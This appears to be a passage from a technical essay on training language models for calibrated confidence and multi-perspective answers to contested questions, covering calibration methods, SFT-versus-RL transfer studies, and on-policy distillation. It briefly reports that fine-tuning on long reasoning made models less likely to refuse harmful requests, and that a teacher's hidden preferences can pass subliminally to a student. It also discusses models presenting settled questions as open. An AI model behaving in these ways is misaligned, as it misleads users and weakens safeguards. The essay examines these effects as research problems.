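The remedy carried over unevenly between tasks. After training on tool use, Qwen's expected calibration error on chemistry was 0.358 with the remedy and 0.599 without it. After training on chemistry, its error on tool use was 0.307 with the remedy and 0.329 without it, compared with 0.324 before any training. The remedy can also overcorrect. In one chemistry run, Qwen was right half the time but gave an average confidence of 38 percent.

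Large models aren't inevitably overconfident, despite the paper's "Scaling Law of Miscalibration". On the same chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8 percent of the time and stated an average confidence of 83.8 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 72 percent of the time and stated nearly 100 percent confidence. Newer models have replaced both. The developers of these two models haven't disclosed enough about the training to explain the difference.

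A teacher's certainty can also show outside the confidence line. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" in a model's mathematical reasoning. When the model saw the full solution, the count fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8. The responses were also much shorter, but the rate still fell from about 14 to about 5 per thousand tokens.

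Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view and 800 written without it. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 55 percent to 20 percent with the first set and to 51 percent with the second. Both sets contained only correct answers, so the harm came from how the responses were written. CaOPD would not prevent this, because it replaces the confidence figure at the end and leaves the teacher's prose unchanged. A student model could still learn to write a one-sided, confident essay on voting and then state a modest confidence percentage.

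### What can be right or wrong in a contested answer

All these experiments grade each answer as right or wrong against an answer key. On compulsory voting, such a key could cover how a fine affects turnout or what share of scholars hold a position, but not whether voting should be voluntary.

RLCR could in principle train a model's confidence in the factual claims. To apply it to the verdict, a developer would have to choose a substitute for the truth, and the model's confidence would then be about that substitute. Suppose the answer key marks the majority position among scholars as correct. A model that is 95 percent sure most scholars favour voluntary voting would learn to say it is 95 percent confident that voting should be voluntary, which would mislead readers even though it is calibrated against the key.

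Zhang and colleagues' version of their remedy for tasks without an objective checker has the same problem. It replaces the success rate with the share of the student's attempts that agree with the teacher's answer. On chemistry this worked almost as well as real checking, with an ECE of 0.271 instead of 0.266, but the teacher there had seen a correct solution. On compulsory voting, if the teacher favoured voluntary voting and the student always agreed with it, the method would produce 100 percent confidence in a disputed verdict.

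Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) propose a more promising design in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They extended RLCR so that a model gives several answers at once, each with its own confidence. In one medical example, the model assigns 0.40 to tuberculosis, 0.30 to pneumonia and 0.30 to bronchitis. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. On a set of diagnostic cases, the model's three answers included an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. However, accuracy on a single diagnosis fell from 55 to 43 percent.

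The numbers in this format are chances of being right, though they look like the weights in a weighted answer. Puri and colleagues tested the format only on questions with known correct answers. A developer could adapt it to contested questions by scoring the numbers against expert shares with the quadratic penalty. The answer would then have to present the numbers as levels of expert support, not as the model's confidence in each position.

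The privileged-teacher problem also affects the earlier suggestion of using the student as its own teacher, with survey results in the prompt. Such a teacher can confidently write "about six in ten" because the prompt contains the figure. The student would learn to write figures just as confidently on questions whose surveys it has never seen. To correct this, the developer could adapt the remedy by asking the student for the share eight times without the survey, counting how often its answer falls within five points of the survey figure, and training it to state that rate as its confidence in the figure. A student that succeeds three times in eight should say that the figure is uncertain, or give a range.

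### Confidence in long answers

A single confidence score is too coarse for an answer that contains a dozen claims. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, rewards a long answer by its effect on a reader, without labelling each claim. A language model acts as the reader and, after reading the long answer, assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is a logarithmic score that depends on the probability the reader gave to the correct one. A passage that states a doubtful fact too firmly leads the reader into a confident mistake and lowers the reward.

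This approach could suit contested questions, because the related question might be which position a randomly chosen scholar holds. A reader of the weighted answer would forecast 60/30/10 and get the best possible average score. After the one-sided answer, the reader would have little idea how many scholars favour fines.

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A language model checked each sentence against web pages and scored its factual accuracy, and training rewarded confidence scores close to the accuracy score. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on one set of questions about people, places and other topics, and tested it on that set and two others.

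All versions began with one round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on sentences with their correct scores. After a second round of SFT, the expected calibration error, measured in a way that allows for partly true sentences, was between 0.15 and 0.28 on the three sets. It was between 0.05 and 0.11 when the second round used GRPO instead, and between 0.04 and 0.06 when it used DPO. So rewards and paired comparisons taught calibrated confidence in factual prose better than demonstrations did.

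The LoVeC team attributes this partly to the order of the scores. When the correct score is 10, the SFT loss treats 9 and 0 alike as wrong tokens, whereas their reward penalizes 0 much more. Always writing the most probable score could also have hurt the SFT models. If 60 percent of similar sentences deserve a 10 and the rest a 2, a model that learned those proportions perfectly would always write 10, although the average is 6.8. But SFT with a numerical loss didn't help, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

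Multi-perspective answers add a difficulty that these factual tests lack, because a sentence can accurately report a false claim. "Opponents of fines argue that they have no effect on turnout" is true if opponents do argue this, even if fines raise turnout by ten points. A checker that assesses only the attribution would reward high confidence, and the reader might believe the false claim. Assessing only the claim would penalise the model for reporting a real argument. The answer should therefore express confidence in the attribution and the claim separately, for example by adding that the evidence suggests fines do raise turnout.

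Calibrating each sentence also doesn't guarantee that the whole answer is calibrated. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* about systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and it applies equally to prose. If an answer has ten claims, each with a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35 percent if the errors are independent and 90 percent if they always occur together.

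Lin and colleagues also found that averaging over whole tasks could hide overconfidence in the later steps. In an answer on voting, averaging could hide errors on one side of the dispute. Suppose the model states every factual claim with 80 percent confidence, and 90 percent of its claims supporting voluntary voting are true but only 70 percent of those supporting fines are. If there are equally many of each, the ECE is zero, yet the answer understates the evidence for voluntary voting and overstates the evidence for fines. A developer would find this only by measuring calibration separately for each position.

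## Whether the training carries over to new topics and fields

A developer can write demonstrations or collect ratings for only a small fraction of the questions users will ask, so the training has to change how the model answers questions that were not in its training. Whether it does depends partly on how different those questions are from the training questions, and studies that claim "generalisation" test very different kinds of differences between the two.

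### Four kinds of transfer

Suppose a developer has trained a model to give the weighted answer to "Should the law require citizens to vote?" The easiest transfer is to new wording, such as "Everyone should have to vote, right?", because the model only has to recognise a question it has practised. A new topic of the same kind, such as lowering the voting age, involves different arguments but is still a policy that people support or oppose. A new field, such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics, requires the model to know what specialists think, and their positions may not divide into two sides.

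The last kind of transfer is to another language or culture. Translating the voting question into Chinese doesn't change the positions, but answering it for a reader in Australia, where voting is already compulsory, changes which positions are mainstream. Hoffmann and colleagues similarly describe gun control as a heated issue in the United States but not in Europe.

Two main studies trained models to present several views. The neutral-answer study by Hoffmann and colleagues tests new wording and new topics, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* tests both of these and translation into Chinese. Neither tests a new field of expertise or another culture. The evidence on new fields comes mostly from models trained on mathematics and tested on science or code.

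Some parts of a weighted answer should transfer more easily than others. The habit of setting out several positions with reasons is useful on every contested question, but a particular weighting of those positions, such as 60/30/10, applies to only one. A study can show that the habit transfers without showing whether the model weights positions well on new topics.

### Thirty new controversies

Hoffmann and colleagues applied their ten question templates to 30 topics that were not in the training data, such as gerrymandering, nuclear energy and trade tariffs. This produced 300 questions, compared with 890 on the trained topics. The table gives percentages for answers written with an added instruction to be neutral. For oversimplification, lower is better.

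| Training | Neutral, trained topics | Neutral, new topics | Detailed, trained topics | Detailed, new topics | Over-simplified, trained topics | Over-simplified, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80.56 | 79.67 | 36.85 | 30.67 | 58.20 | 57.00 |
| SFT (LoRA) | 96.85 | 97.67 | 58.31 | 66.00 | 31.24 | 31.33 |
| SFT, then RL (LoRA) | 98.99 | 99.33 | 84.94 | 86.00 | 8.31 | 9.33 |
| SFT (all parameters) | 94.94 | 92.33 | 80.00 | 53.67 | 42.25 | 53.33 |
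| SFT, then RL (all parameters) | 96.83 | 95.03 | 84.05 | 62.91 | 37.75 | 38.23 |

The LoRA version with SFT and RL did as well on new topics as on trained ones. Its neutrality was 98.99 percent on trained topics and 99.33 percent on new ones, and the other two measures differed by about a point. There was no significant difference overall, on slanted questions, or on questions asking for the model's own opinion. A test of this size would detect a large drop in neutrality but could miss one of a point or two.

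Training all the parameters gave a different result. The share of answers with supporting detail fell from 80 percent on trained topics to 53.67 percent on new ones after SFT, and from 84.05 to 62.91 percent after SFT and RL. The new topics may have been slightly harder, because the untrained model's share also fell by 6 points, but that leaves drops of about 20 and 15 points unexplained. Neutrality fell by only 2 or 3 points. We would expect this pattern if the models had memorised facts from the demonstrations, because a model trained on the drinking age could still give both sides on gerrymandering but would lack memorised facts to support them.

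In this study, the number of trained parameters mattered more for transfer than the choice between imitation and reward. RL recovered some of the detail that full SFT lost on new topics, but the model still did much worse on new topics than on trained ones. Full SFT ran for 1,000 steps of 64 examples each, so it trained on each of the 132 demonstrations nearly 500 times. The LoRA version of SFT trained on each one nearly 400 times, but it updated only about 6 million parameters, which may have been too few to memorise them.

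The comparison is imperfect, though. Full SFT used the lowest learning rate that the researchers tried, and the full RL stage ran for 8,000 steps, four times as many as the LoRA stage. A lower learning rate or fewer steps might have kept more of the detail on new topics.

The new topics also resemble the old ones. The training data covered genetically modified food, fracking and voting rights for felons, while the new topics included genetic engineering, offshore drilling and voter ID laws. All of them are American controversies, and the same ten templates mostly present each one as something to support or oppose. This test would suit a topic like compulsory voting well, but not a question with five serious positions. One answer that the annotators rated highly mentions "two main points of view" at the start, a framing that would be wrong for such a question.

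The lack of fact-checking also matters more on new topics, because the model can't repeat facts that a writer found sources for. A good score for detail is therefore even weaker evidence of accuracy. The answer with the wrong date for the American tax ruling on cryptocurrency was on one of these topics.

### From everyday dilemmas to political questions

Fu and colleagues trained their models on everyday situations, with perspectives written mostly by GPT-4, and tested them on OvertonBench, which they call OP-Bench. Its 60 social and political questions come with views that people wrote themselves, so both the topics and the source of the reference views are new. The table compares these results with those on the team's own test set. "Prompted" means the researchers asked an untrained model for several perspectives.

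| Model | Own test set, prompted | Own test set, trained | OP-Bench, prompted | OP-Bench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

Training helped every model on the new questions, but much less than on the team's own test set. Llama's score more than doubled on the team's test but rose by only 8 percent on OP-Bench. The two tests measure coverage differently, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

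The trained Qwen3-8B beat GPT-5.4 by 8 points on the team's own test but scored slightly lower on OP-Bench, at 0.428 compared with 0.441. The OP-Bench gap amounts to less than one fully covered question out of 60, so the two models are about equal there. The trained model's 8-point lead disappeared on OP-Bench, which suggests that much of it came from learning what kind of perspective the reference lists contain.

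The gains were also uneven on the 15 questions about politics and policy. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.265 to 0.363, while Qwen2.5-3B rose only from 0.258 to 0.273. Each question has roughly six groups of opinion, so the smaller gain means covering one or two more groups across all 15 questions. Without a model trained by SFT alone to compare against, it is again unclear whether the demonstrations or the rewards produced the transfer.

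To test new wording, Fu and colleagues compared a friendly request, a request for arguments on both sides and a short instruction. They call the results stable because the variance between the three average scores was only about 0.04 or 0.05, but the paper doesn't state the scale. If the scores are in percentage points, the three averages typically differed from their mean by about 0.2 points, which would be impressive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical difference would be about 20 percentage points. The first reading fits the paper's conclusion better.

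The Chinese test is easier to interpret. On questions translated into Chinese, the trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 59.1 on lists of five perspectives, compared with 36.8 for the prompted version. In English, with the same checking model, the scores were 71.6 and 50.0. Both versions did worse in Chinese, but training added about 22 points in both languages. This is good evidence that the benefit of training isn't limited to English. It is little evidence that the benefit extends across cultures, because the team translated the questions without collecting perspectives from Chinese speakers.

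### Does imitation only memorise?

The wider debate is about whether RL generalises better than SFT, whatever the subject. A January 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues popularised the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of that work. It reports that Chu's team found that models trained by SFT did well on familiar tasks but often failed when the instructions changed, and that models given RL after SFT coped better.

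One of the tasks is a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings always count as 10. With two kings and two twos, a correct answer is 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. If the instructions then change the value of face cards to 5, that answer is wrong, and the model should find an answer such as 5 × 5 − 2 ÷ 2.

Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct final answers. It won 71 percent of games under the training rule but none when face cards counted as 5. When they gave the model the new rule but scored its answers by the old one, it won 68 percent. It could therefore still play the game, but it applied the old rule instead of the one in its instructions, because that rule had never changed during training.

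They tried two changes to the demonstrations. One varied the value of the face cards, and the other added worked reasoning before the answer. These are the percentages of games that Llama won:

| Training | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 12 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 10 | 0 |
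| SFT, worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 83 | 18 |
| SFT, both changes | 97 | 93 | 90 | 23 |
| short SFT, then RL | 92 | 87 | 72 | 37 |

Varying the rules taught the model to read them, but helped little with numbers above 10 and not at all with five cards. Adding worked reasoning helped in both cases. SFT with varied rules and worked reasoning beat RL except with five cards. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, varying the names of the moves raised Llama's success with new names from zero to between 85 and 91 percent. SFT with both changes also beat RL there, but that comparison means less because the RL version solved only 43 percent of even the familiar puzzles.

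For contested questions, this suggests that a model may learn anything constant in its demonstrations as a fixed rule. If every demonstration presents two sides, the model may present two sides on every question. If the majority position always comes first with about 60 percent support, the model may copy that figure instead of estimating the actual level of support. A developer can vary the number of positions, their order and their levels of support without changing the training method.

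Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, attribute much of the difference between RL and SFT to the amount of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other sets of tasks, including science and planning. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks. But RL had used eight attempts at each problem, so they enlarged the SFT data to match.

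When trained on about 39,000 correct solutions, the number RL had produced, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks. With about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers added, SFT matched RL. The researchers suggest that many of those attempts still contained useful reasoning. That wouldn't justify adding equal-thirds answers to demonstrations for contested questions, because a model that imitated them would learn false balance.

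Some of RL's advantage in this comparison may come from giving answers in the expected form rather than from better reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the original model scored 9.2 percent, the RL model 45.7 and a model trained by SFT on solutions from Qwen3-14B 1.1. Most questions on that test have ten options, so guessing should score about 10 percent. The SFT model scored far below that, probably because it was failing to give its answers in the expected form.

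How well SFT transfers can also depend on the length of training, so a study that stops early may underestimate it. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but only slightly better at some other tasks, and worse at a few. Performance on several of those tasks recovered with further training. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions was 63.3 percent, up from 44.1 before training, and its score on a coding test had risen from 37.5 to 55.1.

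Repetition helped even when the number of training steps stayed the same. The model scored 59.9 percent on the science questions after seeing 2,500 examples eight times, compared with 46.8 percent after seeing 20,000 examples once. Clear overfitting appeared only with 16 passes and a constant, high learning rate. These results are compatible with those of Hoffmann and colleagues, whose models saw each demonstration hundreds of times.

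The quality of the solutions also mattered. Ren and colleagues found that training on NuminaMath, whose solutions are weaker, lowered the science score to 38.4 percent. Training on worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised it to 53.0 percent. The model must therefore have learned something more general than mathematical facts, such as how to check its work. Smaller models given the same kind of data gained little and mostly produced longer answers.

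The result most relevant to contested questions, though a less prominent one, comes from AlpacaEval, which rates answers to open-ended requests. Qwen3-14B scored 1.42 after training on the full solutions and 2.11 after training on only their short final explanations. The other two models in the comparison showed the same pattern. Training on long reasoning helped most with problems that have a correct answer, but training on clear explanations seemed to carry over better to ordinary prose. Some unwanted effects also carried over, since training on long reasoning made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

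These replies make the slogan look too strong, but they don't show that rewards are unnecessary. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model already trained with RL on each game, and kept only its correct answers. Hou and colleagues' best mixture, which beat RL on the other tasks, took 90 percent of its data from the RL-trained model. In both cases, SFT used data that rewards had helped produce. The results fit the earlier argument that a developer can use rewards to find good answers and then teach them by imitation.

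All of these experiments also use tasks with known correct answers. A model that learns to check its arithmetic can use that skill in physics, but it can't use a similar check to find out how many philosophers accept a position. The experiments are a useful guide to varying demonstrations and choosing how long to train, but they don't show whether SFT or RL is better at teaching a model to weight positions accurately in a new field.

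### How far a teacher's behaviour spreads

On-policy distillation can spread a teacher's behaviour well beyond the training questions, but the effect depends on how closely the teacher and student are related. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that shared the student's base model with teachers built on a different one. A same-origin teacher was typically the student after further RL.

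Student models trained on English mathematics problems were tested on mathematics in Chinese, long chains of problems, code and science. Students with same-origin teachers came close to their teachers' scores whenever the teacher was the stronger model. Training these students on code or science questions also improved their mathematics. Students with teachers of a different origin improved mainly on the kind of question they trained on. One 7-billion-parameter student learned less from a stronger 14-billion-parameter teacher of a different origin than from a weaker teacher of its own origin and size.

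Origin may not be the whole explanation, because in the pairings the researchers describe most fully, the different-origin teachers were also larger than the students. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared origin matters because it makes the two models more compatible. Earlier findings on subliminal learning are consistent with this. A teacher's preference for an animal passed much more strongly to a student that had started from the same model.

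The student models seem to have learned a way of reasoning more than the answers to particular problems. Li and colleagues made three sets of 25,000 problems: ones the teacher solved in all four attempts, ones it never solved, and a random selection. Training on each set produced nearly the same final accuracy. Even grade-school problems gave more than 80 percent of the usual improvement.

Carryover can also be harmful. One mathematics teacher was worse at science than its student, and training with it lowered the student's science score, whether the training questions were about mathematics or science. When each subject had its own expert teacher, the teachers interfered with one another, and changing the mixture improved some skills but worsened others. If a developer used one teacher for mathematics and another for political questions, the mathematics teacher might also affect the political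 answers.

The study's tasks were mathematics, code, science and following instructions, so it supports only a limited conclusion about contested questions. Setting out several positions is a way of answering, and it might carry over from politics to philosophy if the teacher and student share an origin. Using the student itself as the teacher, with survey results in its prompt, would meet that condition. But the student might still learn to write "about six in ten" in a new field without learning when it is true.

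### When settled questions start to look open

If the habit of presenting several views spreads widely, it may also spread to questions that have one good answer. When someone asks whether Australia fines people who don't vote, a model should say that it does, but one with too strong a habit might reply that opinions differ. OpenAI's rules forbid this kind of "false neutrality".

Neither of the two main training studies measured whether the trained model also gives two sides to settled questions. Hoffmann and colleagues excluded topics with a scientific consensus, so a model that gave two sides to every question could get a perfect neutrality score. The result of 99.33 percent on new topics shows that the model consistently gives two sides, but not that it does so only when a question is contested.

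A few of their topics come close to the boundary. Women's rights is one of the 30 new topics, so the templates produced the question "Are you against women's rights?" Only 2 of the best model's 300 answers failed the neutrality test, so at least 8 of the 10 answers on women's rights passed. Those answers may have been sensible, because the judge's instructions asked for views in proportion. But someone would have to read them to find out whether the model had treated equal rights for women as an open question.

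There are good reasons to expect some spillover to uncontested questions. In the card-game experiment, the model ignored a rule because the rule never changed during training. Every topic in the neutral-answer data is contested, so a model can do well in training without distinguishing questions on which informed people disagree from those on which they don't. Similarly, Fu and colleagues made sure that every situation in the OP-GRPO data had at least five perspectives, so the model never trained on a question for which one answer was enough.

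A fairly simple remedy in SFT is to include settled questions with direct answers among the demonstrations, which are much easier to write than weighted answers. The best examples would be close to contested topics, such as whether Australia fines non-voters, so that the subject alone doesn't indicate which kind of answer to give. Nobody appears to have tested how many are needed.

Adding settled questions to the training data would not be enough for OP-GRPO, because its reward doesn't penalise invented positions. A model that gave the correct answer along with distinct but baseless objections would score as well as one that gave only the correct answer, unless the scorer also measured validity.

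Testing whether the model also presents settled questions as open requires measuring how often it gives several positions on contested questions and how often it does so on settled ones. Even a low rate on settled questions can matter, because most questions people ask are not contested. Suppose 5 in every 100 questions are contested, and the model gives several positions on all of them but also on one in ten of the other 95. Its score on contested questions would be perfect, but it would give about 9.5 multi-perspective answers to settled questions for every 5 to contested ones. About two-thirds of its multi-perspective answers would therefore present a settled matter as open.
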